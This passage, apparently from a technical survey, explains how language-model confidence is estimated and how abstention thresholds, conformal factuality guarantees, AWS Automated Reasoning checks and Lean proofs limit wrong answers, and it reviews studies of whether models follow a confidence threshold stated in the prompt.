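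An operator with enough labelled questions can also skip calibration and pick a threshold that gives an acceptable error rate on those questions. Conformal methods extend this approach to provide a guarantee.

The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of answers:

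ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, warn against using calibration error to compare models of different ability. If two models always claim 100% confidence, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, their calibration errors are 0.10 and 0.40, even though neither model's confidence shows which answers to doubt. When Yang and colleagues controlled for accuracy, for example by using only questions that both models got right or both got wrong, the model that had looked better calibrated often turned out to be worse.

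### Where the confidence number comes from

A language model does not come with a reliable estimate of κ. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tests 27 ways to estimate it. Eleven need only the model's text, so they work with any hosted model. The other 16 need token probabilities or other internal data.

A common way to compare them is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC for the ten questions above is 0.83.

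**Token probabilities** are the source of confidence scores that needs the least extra computation, because the model calculates them anyway. However, they measure how likely a wording is, not how likely the answer is to be true. If a model would write "three months" 45% of the time and "3 months" another 45%, each wording scores only 45%, although the model gives the same answer 90% of the time. Multiplying token probabilities also gives long answers lower scores, so developers often use an average per token instead.

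**Stated confidence** is a number that the model writes when asked how sure it is. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence on questions about tables had an AUROC of just 0.52, where 0.5 is chance level. The model also may not give a usable number. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) asked GPT-4.1 mini for ratings and could read them for 39 of 50 science questions but only 3 of 50 competition mathematics problems.

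**P(True)** is the probability a model gives to the token "True" when it is shown its own answer and asked whether the answer is true. The model judges the answer with the same knowledge that produced it, which is a weakness. On the questions about tables, P(True) scored 0.57. It did better in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), which used school science questions. For the small model Phi-2, the calibration error fell from 0.134 with average token probability to between 0.064 and 0.080 with P(True), depending on the prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the error fell only from 0.383 to between 0.320 and 0.339.

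**Agreement between samples** means asking the same question many times and measuring how often the answers match. Semantic entropy refines this by first grouping answers that have the same meaning, such as "three months" and "3 months", then measuring how spread out the groups are. On the questions about tables, these methods scored about 0.74 to 0.75, far above the two kinds of self-assessment. They take several times as much computation, and they can miss a mistake that the model repeats every time.

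Ding measured this with 265,000 samples. On GPQA, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but about equally accurate. Some of the consistency came from the order of the options rather than the science. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer kept the same content for only 35% of 48 questions.

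**Probes** are small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer is correct. They need access to the model's internals and, for training, many answers labeled right or wrong. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe with semantic entropy on general-knowledge questions.

| Model | Semantic entropy (AUROC) | Probe (AUROC) |
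|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

Neither method was best in every case, and combining them usually worked better than using either alone. The combination helped most at strict settings. On biomedical questions, Ministral 8B had to decline nearly everything to get its error rate below 15% with semantic entropy or the other entropy scores. Adding the probe lowered the error rate it could reach without doing so. Ding also found that combining agreement, stated confidence and P(True) improved calibration on the science questions, but there were only 50 questions, so the differences in ranking could be due to chance.

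AUROC depends on the model and the questions, so a good score in one experiment is weak evidence of a good score in another. When Kumaran and colleagues probed Gemma 3 27B before it answered difficult factual questions, the probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 achieved by the model's own corrected token probabilities.

### Thresholds that nobody set

Models also seem to apply their own threshold. Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o a fifth option, to abstain, and a prompt that urged it to be careful. They then compared its choices with the confidence they had measured when it had to answer. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. Under the reject rule, this would correspond to a penalty for an error that is a little over three times the reward for a correct answer.

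GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions, all of which had a correct option, but its accuracy on those it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. It shifted gradually from answering to abstaining as its confidence fell, so it still answered many questions at low confidence and declined many at high confidence.

In Gemma 3 27B, the researchers could raise or lower confidence by adding a pattern to the model's activations. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions at the lowest confidence setting and 7.0% at the highest, which is good evidence that its confidence affects whether it abstains. But accuracy among the questions it answered differed by only 5.5 percentage points (59.2% and 53.7%), so making the model more cautious removed many correct answers along with the wrong ones.

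### Chain-of-Self-Questioning

A developer who can use only prompts can still make the decision whether to answer explicit. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) presents a method called Chain-of-Self-Questioning, in which the model lists the pieces of information it needs to answer the question and gives each one a confidence score. If the average score is at least a threshold t, the model answers using the pieces it has accepted. Otherwise, it abstains.

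Şenol tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet, on 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. The baseline prompt asked the model to reason and then choose an option.

| Method | Coverage | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| Self-questioning, t = 0.5 | 94.5% | 10.9% | 11.5% |
| Self-questioning, t = 0.8 | 93.7% | 10.5% | 11.2% |
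| Self-questioning, t = 0.9 | 87.6% | 8.9% | 10.3% |

Both error rates fell for all eleven models. Part of the fall in wrong answers came from answering fewer questions, since declining the same number at random would have reduced wrong answers to 11.5%. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.8 changed very little because most of the confidence scores were already above 0.8.

Only 31% of the abstentions at t = 0.9 fell on questions that the baseline got wrong. The system therefore withheld about two correct answers for every mistake it avoided. Whether that is worthwhile depends on L, and the reject rule's scoring system gives an answer. The average scores per question would be:

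| Cost of an error | Baseline | Self-questioning, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| L = 3 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| L = 9 | −0.31 | −0.01 |

Self-questioning becomes worthwhile once the penalty for an error is about twice the reward for a correct answer. When the penalty L is 9, which makes 0.9 the right confidence threshold, self-questioning does much better than the baseline but no better than declining every question.

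The accuracy at a given threshold also changed with the set of questions. On 300 short factual questions from Google users, tested with five models, self-questioning at t = 0.9 cut wrong answers from 41.2% to 27.4% of all questions. The models answered 83% of the questions, and a third of those answers were still wrong. Şenol states clearly that the threshold is not a probability, and an operator who took 0.9 to mean 90% accuracy would be badly misled.

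Şenol did not compare the method with simpler ones, such as asking for a single confidence score, so the results don't show that listing the information first is what helps. On TruthfulQA, eight of the eleven models scored between 89.0% and 89.2% when asked directly, including models as different as Mistral 7B and GPT-5.5. The questions or the answer key may have limited these scores more than the models' abilities did.

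### Cases that a threshold handles badly

The reject rule assumes one answer with one probability of being correct. A long answer contains many claims, and the result depends on how the software combines their confidences. Suppose an answer about a contract makes ten claims, nine with a confidence of 0.99 and one with 0.3. The average is 0.92, so the answer passes a threshold of 0.9 even though one claim is probably false. Multiplying the ten values, which treats them as independent, gives 0.27, and the answer fails. But multiplication can also reject a long answer in which every claim is likely to be correct, since twenty claims at 0.98 each give only 0.67.

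Şenol also tried a version that checks the weakest claim. The model labels some claims as critical, and the system abstains if any of these has a confidence below 0.4. This would block the contract answer if the model labelled the doubtful claim as critical. On TruthfulQA, this version made almost no difference to the rate of wrong answers (8.9% either way), but questions with short answers are a poor test of it.

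A system could instead delete the doubtful claim and keep the other nine. This preserves more of the answer, but it is dangerous if the doubtful claim is an exception. Suppose a model has high confidence that the notice period is three months, but less confidence that senior staff must give six. If the second claim is true, deleting it gives a senior employee a wrong answer with no sign of doubt. It would be safer to keep the claim and mark it as uncertain.

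A false premise causes a different problem. Suppose an employee asks when the company doubled its notice period, though it never did. A model that accepts the premise may answer "2024" with high confidence, and may give the same answer every time it is sampled. The only correct reply is that the notice period never doubled. Abstaining is better than inventing a year, but "I don't know" leaves the employee believing in the change.

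Self-questioning has an advantage here, because the model may list "the company doubled the notice period" among the things it needs to know and give it a low score. If that score is 0.1 and the list has fewer than nine items, the average will be below 0.9 and the system will abstain. It could also help the user by saying which item failed.

The hardest errors to block are misconceptions that the model expresses with high confidence. In the ten-question example, blocking the mistake on question 4 would require a threshold above 0.93, which would also block the correct answers to questions 5, 6 and 8. Ding found that such errors are common on difficult questions. GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong on 28% of the GPQA questions for every person who ran the test, even though they had written their own prompts. Some of these apparent errors may be faults in the answer key.

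Asking a second model is only a partial remedy, because different companies' models make some of the same errors. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 71% of the time, compared with 38% expected by chance. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 67% and 31%. These rates are based on only about 15 questions each, and a similar gap for Claude Opus 4.7 was not statistically significant. Still, agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it appears. To catch an error that both models make, the system needs outside evidence, such as a document that contradicts the answer.

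## Guaranteed error rates and formal checks

A confidence threshold of 0.9 does not by itself keep errors below 10%, as Şenol's results showed. Some methods offer guarantees, but each depends on an assumption. Statistical guarantees limit how often a system is wrong if new questions resemble those the operator used to set it up. Formal guarantees establish that a particular answer follows from stated rules if both the rules and the answer are correctly translated into logic.

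### Setting a threshold on held-out questions

The error rate that an operator measures on held-out questions (ones with known answers that played no part in building the system) may be low by luck, so the operator needs a margin of safety. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, add one as follows:

1. The model answers the held-out questions. Software gives each answer a confidence score and marks it right or wrong.
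2. For each possible cut-off, software counts the answers that pass and the mistakes among them.
3. From these counts, it calculates an upper bound on the true error rate.
4. It picks the cut-off that lets through the most answers while keeping the bound at or below the operator's target.

Suppose the target error rate is 10%, and four of the 100 held-out answers that pass a cut-off are wrong. If the true error rate were 10%, four or fewer mistakes would occur only 2.4% of the time, so the operator can be more than 95% confident that the true rate is lower. With five mistakes, the chance rises to 5.8% and the cut-off fails, even though the measured error rate is 5%. Stricter targets need more data. Even if the model makes no mistakes, it takes 59 answers to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%.

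Dong and Shinnou tested seven older models, using agreement between ten sampled answers as the confidence score. These are three of the results on multiple-choice common-sense questions:

| Model | Error rate with no abstention | Answered at a 10% target | Answered at a 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16.8% | 87% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | 61% | 39% |
| Vicuna 13B | 34.7% | 13% | 4% |

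For Vicuna at the 5% target, the method found an acceptable cut-off in only 14 of 100 random splits of the data. In the other 86, it reported that the target was unattainable, which is more useful to an operator than a threshold that doesn't work. The error rate in those 14 splits averaged 5.5%, above the target. When almost every cut-off fails, the few that pass may do so by luck. The published algorithm also omits the main theorem's correction for trying many cut-offs.

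### Conformal factuality

For long answers, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, delete only the doubtful claims. They use conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that set error limits from held-out examples without assuming anything about how the model works. The procedure is:

1. GPT-4 answers the held-out questions and splits each answer into separate claims.
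2. Software scores every claim. In the version that worked best, GPT-4 writes five more answers to the same question and checks how many of them support the claim.
3. People mark each claim true or false.
4. For each answer, software records r, the score of the highest-scoring false claim. Keeping only claims that score above r would leave no false ones.
5. Software sorts these values and picks one of them as the cut-off.
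6. When a new question arrives, the system splits and scores the answer in the same way, deletes every claim at or below the cut-off, and has GPT-4 join the rest into readable text.

With n held-out answers and a tolerated error rate of α, the cut-off is

q = the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of r₁, …, rₙ

where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose the target is 10% and there are 19 held-out answers. Then 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the cut-off is the 18th smallest value. Eight answers have no false claims and go at the bottom of the list. The next nine values run from 0.10 to 0.60, and the last two are 0.71 and 0.85. The cut-off is therefore 0.71. A new answer about resigning might then come out like this:

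| Claim | Score | True? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The notice period is three months. | 0.95 | Yes | Kept |
| You must resign in writing. | 0.88 | Yes | Kept |
| The company may pay you instead of having you work your notice. | 0.64 | Yes | Deleted |
| You lose any unused holiday. | 0.40 | No | Deleted |

In the proof, the new answer has its own unknown value of r. If the new question is like the old ones, that value is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 positions among the 19 known values. In 18 of the 20 positions, it is no higher than the cut-off, and the filter removes every false claim. So the probability that all the remaining claims are true is at least 90%. The proof also assumes that GPT-4 adds nothing when it joins the claims together.

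The proof does not depend on how good the scores are. Random scores would give the same guarantee, but the cut-off would have to be so high that the system would keep little text. Better scores let it keep more.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 questions of each of three types, and did the fact-checking themselves. About a quarter of GPT-4's short biographies were free of false claims, and raising this to about 80% required deleting around half the claims. For factual questions from Google users, raising the share of answers without false claims by about 15 percentage points required deleting a quarter of the claims. For mathematics, a similar gain required deleting about a tenth.

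The filter can only delete, so it cannot correct a wrong answer. In one mathematics problem, GPT-4 had to add three powers of i, the square root of −1, and gave i⁻²⁵ as i instead of −i. The filter removed that step and the wrong total, leaving the user to finish the calculation.

### Keeping more of the answer

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, combined four scores, choosing weights that keep as many claims as possible. On medical questions with a 90% target, this raised the share of claims kept from 24% to 39%.

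They also let the guaranteed probability vary between answers. When they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required deleting nearly the whole reply, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. The method calibrates these figures, so about 60% to 65% of the answers with a figure in that range should be free of errors. But a patient may have little use for a vaccine schedule that has a 37% chance of containing a mistake, and a variable guarantee is unsuitable for a program that acts on answers without checking them.

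*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) keeps the target fixed. Three models estimate the probability that each claim is true, and software combines their estimates and ranks the claims. It then adds claims in order while the product of their probabilities stays above a cut-off. If the estimates are 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, the product falls from 0.98 to 0.93, 0.84 and 0.50, so a cut-off of 0.8 keeps the first three claims. The method uses a separate cut-off for each group of questions, such as requests for medical information and requests for advice on what to do.

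At a 90% target on medical questions, this method kept 50% of claims, compared with 31% for Cherian and colleagues' method and 2% for Mohri and Hashimoto's. The gap with Cherian and colleagues may be smaller, since they kept 39% in their own tests on the same collection of questions.

### What the percentage counts

Conformal factuality counts an answer with no claims as a success, because it contains no false claims. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, applied the filter to GPT-6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, which searched Wikipedia up to three times before answering. On questions from Google users with a 95% target, the filter kept only 11% of the claims.

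With the filter, about 83 of every 100 questions got an empty answer. The other 17 got some text, which contained an unsupported claim in about two cases. When empty answers count as successes, 98% of outputs passed, well above the target, but only 89% of the answers with any content did. The filter also reduced the share of questions that got a fully supported answer from 65% to about 15%. These rates come from only 60 questions, but any filter scored this way could meet a 90% target while returning nothing for nine questions in ten and a false answer to the tenth.

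Dong and Shinnou's method avoids this problem because it limits selective risk, an error rate that excludes empty answers. An operator comparing products should ask which of the two rates a guarantee covers and how many answers are empty.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as a mistake. Dong and Shinnou marked free-form answers as correct if software rated them similar enough to a reference answer, which could let "six months" pass when the correct answer is "three months". Cherian and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo label the medical claims. In their biography experiment, the scores were so weak that a stricter limit would have left too little text, so the researchers mostly allowed up to three false claims per answer. "Guaranteed with 90% probability" would then mean that nine biographies in ten contain no more than three errors.

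### New questions must resemble the old ones

The statistical guarantees above depend on exchangeability, which means that if the new question were shuffled in with the held-out ones, nobody could tell which was new. The model, the prompts and the scoring method must also stay the same, because the cut-off reflects the mistakes of this particular system.

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) deliberately broke this assumption. They set the cut-off using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from Qwen3 4B, a much smaller model. The share of answers without false claims could then fall below the target, especially in mathematics. An operator who replaces the model behind a product therefore needs a new set of labelled answers.

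In another test, they replaced some of the true claims in new answers with plausible false ones. The share of error-free answers dropped sharply. Adding enough false claims to the held-out answers restored the guarantee, but many more outputs were empty. An operator would also have to know roughly how many false claims to expect.

Harder questions have a similar effect. When Noh and colleagues set their cut-offs mostly on easy medical questions and then used harder ones, between 65% and 77% of answers were error-free, depending on the group, against a target of 80%. Resampling the held-out questions to look more like the new ones raised the range to between 75% and 84%. This fix requires a sample of the new questions, which an operator may not have when a product launches or its users move to a new subject.

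### An average, not a promise about one answer

Even when exchangeability holds, a 90% guarantee is an average over all questions. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) set one cut-off for eight subjects, with a target of 80% of texts free of false claims. With Gemma 3 12B, 88% of the texts about films met that standard, but only 65% of those about artworks did. A user who asked only about art would have had a much less reliable system than the 80% target suggested.

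Rubashevskii and colleagues reduced this gap by predicting a suitable cut-off from the wording of each question, which brought films to 80% and artworks to 81%. But both versions removed roughly 80 to 90% of the claims in most subjects, including about 81% of the correct ones. The scores evidently did not distinguish true claims from false ones well, so the filter had to delete this much to reach even a modest target.

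Separate cut-offs for each subject make the average more relevant, but it is still an average. In the contract example, the system might answer most questions about notice periods correctly but fail nearly every time the answer depends on who counts as "senior staff". Statisticians have proved that no method can give a useful guarantee for every individual question without further assumptions about the data.

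Results also depend partly on which questions happen to be held out. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly redrew theirs, the measured success rate varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. Part of this variation came from testing on only 25 answers at a time, and a larger held-out set would reduce it. But an operator sets the cut-off once, so the success rate users get depends on a single draw.

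### Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a check that gives a verdict on a single answer. Its Automated Reasoning checks compare a model's answer with an organisation's written policy:

1. A language model turns the policy document into logical rules. According to *VERAFI* (2025), which describes a related system for finance, the rules use SMT-LIB, a standard format for logic problems.
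2. When somebody asks a question, software translates the question and the answer into premises (the facts of the case) and claims (what the answer asserts).
3. A solver, which is a program that searches for contradictions, tests the claims against the rules and premises.

R stands for the rules, P for the premises and C for the claim. In the examples below, from AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*, the policy gives parental leave to employees with at least a year of service.

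| Result | Logical meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | R and P force C to be true | "You qualify", after 18 months of service |
| Invalid | R and P force C to be false | "You qualify", after three months |
| Satisfiable | C could be true or false | "You qualify", after two years, when the policy also requires a form that the answer doesn't mention |
| Impossible | R and P contradict each other | One rule gives all employees holiday and another gives it to none |
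| Translation ambiguous | The software can't settle on one translation | "Can they take leave?", with no indication of who "they" are |

Two further results cover text that is too complex to process in time and text that has nothing to do with the policy.

A strict mode built on these checks should release only answers marked valid. If it blocked only answers marked invalid, the employee who hadn't submitted the form would still be wrongly told to expect leave.

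AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningFinding* defines "valid" narrowly, as true given the premises and the policy rules, and the premises can come from the model's own answer. If the model invents 18 months of service for an employee who started last week, the check can still return "valid" because the conclusion follows from the invented premise and the rules. The operator needs to take such facts from the personnel records.

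### Answers that come with a proof

Mathematics has a stronger version of this check. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, tests every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic, whether a person or a model wrote the proof. Many of the AI results in mathematics in 2026 came with Lean proofs, so mathematicians could accept them without trusting the model.

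Theorem proving in Lean suits a strict mode unusually well. The model can make thousands of failed attempts, but the system releases only a proof that Lean's kernel accepts, and abstains if there is none. Barring a bug in the kernel, selective risk is zero for the statement as written in Lean, however unreliable the model is. Coverage depends on how many statements the model proves.

The same approach can control actions. *LEANGUARD* (2026) presents a check on AI agents that use software tools. Before an agent acts, a procedure backed by a Lean proof decides whether the organisation's policy allows the action, given what the agent has already done. The guarantee covers only the formal version of the policy and relies on trusted inputs, so a mistake in either could allow an action that the organisation meant to forbid.

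### The translation gap

A proof establishes the formal statement, which may differ from what the user asked. Suppose a user asks whether any number has a reciprocal of zero. The answer is no. A model might translate the question as

∃ x : ℝ, 1/x = 0

which reads "there is a real number x such that 1/x = 0". Lean's mathematical library defines division by zero as zero, a convention that saves its users from constantly having to rule out that case. The statement is therefore true in Lean, with x = 0, and the kernel accepts the proof. The system then tells the user that such a number exists. Every step of the proof is sound, but the translation should have included the condition x ≠ 0.

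Policies offer more room for this mistake, because ordinary language is less exact. Suppose a policy grants parental leave after "twelve months' continuous service", and the translation keeps only the number:

total months of service ≥ 12 → qualifies for leave

An employee worked for the company for eight months, left, and has now been back for six. The total is 14 months, so the solver marks "you qualify" as valid. Under the actual policy, the employee needs six more months to qualify. A wrong rule does more damage than a wrong translation of one answer because the check will approve the same mistake for every employee in the same position.

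Some systems described in *FOL-Proof* (2026) look for such errors by translating the logic back into ordinary language and comparing the result with the original. This would catch the error above if the new text read "twelve months in total", but not if it read "twelve months' service", which sounds close enough to the original to pass. *FOL-Proof* uses fixed linguistic rules to work out what a sentence can mean, and a solver then tests whether the model's translation is logically equivalent. No language model decides the outcome, but the method can be no more reliable than its linguistic rules.

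AWS gives each translation a confidence score between 0 and 1, and marks it ambiguous if the score is below a threshold the customer sets. The formal check therefore begins with the same kind of confidence threshold as the statistical methods. The threshold can catch a vague pronoun, but a translation that omits the word "continuous" may still get a high score.

### Which guarantee suits which question

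| | Statistical guarantee | Policy check | Lean proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable questions | Any type for which people can label enough past answers | Questions that written rules settle | Mathematics and other fully formal problems |
| What it covers | The error rate over many questions | One answer | One statement |
| What the user must trust | The labels, and the similarity of new questions to old ones | The policy, its translation, the facts of the case and the solver | The translation of the question and the kernel |

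A biography can have only a statistical guarantee, since no set of rules implies where somebody was born. A proof can settle a new theorem, but there is no large set of similar questions from which to learn an error rate. The contract falls between these two cases. Rules can settle the notice period for a junior employee, but a faithful translation would leave "senior staff" undefined, so for the lead analyst the solver should return "satisfiable" for an answer of three months. That is better than a number with a 90% guarantee, because the employer learns that the contract needs clarifying.

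An operator could also combine the methods by collecting a few hundred past questions about a policy, having people answer them from the original document, and counting how often the solver had marked a wrong answer as valid. Dong and Shinnou's calculation would turn that count into an upper bound on the error rate, including errors from translation. The bound would hold only while new questions resembled the old ones and nobody changed the policy.

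## Whether models obey a confidence threshold stated in the prompt

Telling the model the penalty for a mistake would be much simpler than collecting the labelled questions that statistical guarantees need, or translating a policy into logic for formal checks. An employee who will check the answer anyway could state a penalty of L = 1 (a confidence threshold of t = 0.5), and a payroll team could state L = 9 (t = 0.9). A model has controllable abstention if it adjusts how often it answers to the stated penalty.

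A model can abstain often without following the stated threshold. If it declines 90% of questions whatever the prompt says, it may suit the payroll team but is little use to the employee, who would accept a fair chance of error. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, derives two checks that don't require knowing the model's confidence. The share of questions the model answers must not rise as the threshold t rises. If it declines a question at t = 0.5, it must also decline it at t = 0.9, because a probability below 0.5 is also below 0.9. A model that fails either check can't be applying the threshold to a fixed estimate, though one that passes both can still choose badly which questions to answer.

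### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. It stands for the Production Guild of Great Britain, but each model made up another meaning, such as "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Kalai and colleagues, most of whom have worked for OpenAI, trace such made-up answers to two stages of a model's development.

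In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves that this produces false statements even if the text contains none. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday doesn't follow any. Under simplified assumptions, the model's error rate on facts without a pattern is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong.

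Later training could teach the model to abstain instead, but most well-known benchmarks discourage this because they count only correct answers. A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. At least one plausible answer must have some chance of being right, so guessing it always gives a higher expected score than abstaining. Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, so they tend to keep the ones that guess.

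Two OpenAI models illustrate the problem on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

In the first comparison, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but makes almost four times as many mistakes. With a penalty of 1 for each error, o4-mini would score −0.56 and GPT-5-mini −0.05. When the prompt told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate. Its accuracy had been lower at first because it declined questions it had some chance of getting right.

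### Stating the scoring rule in the question

The last two rows are an example of what Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric, in which the question includes the scoring rule for errors and abstentions. In their version, a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns t and a wrong answer earns 0. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t gives the penalty scale of the reject rule, so the model should still answer only when p is above t. For example, giving 75% credit for an abstention is equivalent to deducting 3 points for a mistake. Teachers have long penalised errors in exams. Open rubrics add the ability to include the penalty in the model's prompt and change it from one question to the next. At t = 0 the prompt instructs the model never to abstain, so a model that is usually cautious need not score lower on accuracy.

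### Four frontier models on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a consistency check. In the check, the model answers the question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer; otherwise it abstains. When the prompt forbids abstaining, the model instead picks the better of the two answers.

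Each cell gives the average score without the check, followed by the score with it:

| Model | L = 0, rule not stated | L = 0, rule stated | L = 1, rule not stated | L = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.22, 0.26 |
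| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.14, 0.17 |

In the first column, the check lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer might reject it even though it also removes mistakes. When the rule is stated, the check improves all four scores at both penalties, so a developer who used these scores would adopt it.

The table also compares stating the rule with adding the check, which matters more for a strict mode. At L = 1, stating the rule raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18, while adding the check without stating the rule raised it to 0.28. The check also did better than the rule for Gemini 3 Pro and about as well for the other two models. With the check in place, stating the rule added only 0.02 to 0.05. However, the check takes three model calls instead of one.

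The models generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At larger penalties, all four scored worse than a program that replied "I don't know" to everything, which would have scored 0. According to figures that Moon reproduces from the *Nature* article, the scores at L = 3 without the check were −0.05 for Gemini 3 Pro, −0.17 for Grok 4, −0.20 for Claude Opus 4.5 and −0.31 for GPT-5. At L = 9 they ranged from −1.01 for Claude Opus 4.5 to −1.50 for Gemini 3 Pro.

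Gemini's score of −1.50 means it got at least a sixth of all the questions wrong, since each mistake lost it 9 points. The instruction in the prompt was to answer only if it was at least 90% likely to be right. The consistency check helped at these penalties too.

### GPT-4o erred in the other direction

To follow a confidence threshold, a model needs some internal measure of its own confidence. Gemma 3 27B appears to have one. When Kumaran and colleagues changed its activations, shifts in confidence between answering and abstaining accounted for about 67% of the effect on abstention, and changes in how the model turned confidence into a decision accounted for about 26%.

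They also gave models multiple-choice questions with instructions to abstain below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o did abstain more as the threshold rose, and its choices depended about equally on the threshold and on its measured confidence. However, it compared the two badly. Leaving aside a small adjustment for difficulty, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when

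threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6 (both in percent)

A model that followed the instruction would switch from answering to abstaining when the threshold equals its confidence. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o switched at a threshold of about 46%, so it would usually decline at a threshold of 60% even though it should answer. At 60% confidence, it switched at about 10%. GPT-4o was therefore too cautious, while the four newer models in the *Nature* test were not cautious enough. The wording may explain part of this difference. Kumaran and colleagues described abstaining as asking an all-knowing model for advice, which may have led GPT-4o to abstain more often than if abstaining had meant admitting ignorance.

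With the prompt that worked on GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases and kept one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. An operator who tried only the first prompt could have concluded that Gemma can't follow a threshold.

### More abstention, but no response to the threshold

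Moon separated the effect of the threshold from the effect of the wording. The main experiment used 12 checkpoints, or saved versions of a model, from three stages in the training of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters each: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. The questions came from TriviaQA and PopQA. Some prompts used the rule as Kalai and colleagues worded it, and others added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain".

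These are the average abstention rates on 500 questions:

| Prompt | No threshold | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule only | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Rule plus "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At t = 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. This increase alone does not show that the models had become properly cautious, because with the line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same change in t lowered abstention by 5.5 points, so the models failed the first of Moon's two checks. They failed the second on an average of 13.5% of questions, and the final version of OLMo 3 failed it on about 40%.

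The models may still have been obeying the threshold when given the extra line, since a model that believed nearly all its answers had less than a 50% chance of being right should decline nearly everything at every threshold. OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions at t = 0.5, and its best guesses on those were right only 32% of the time. But that belief would be too pessimistic for many individual questions. When Moon used better estimates to choose among the same 500 questions, the 12 checkpoints could answer 46% of them on average and get 71% of those right.

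Other wording changes also had more effect than the threshold did. At t = 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule led to abstention rates of 35% and 10%. A line that allowed the model to say "I don't know", with no threshold, led to a rate of 55%.

### Giving the model the probability

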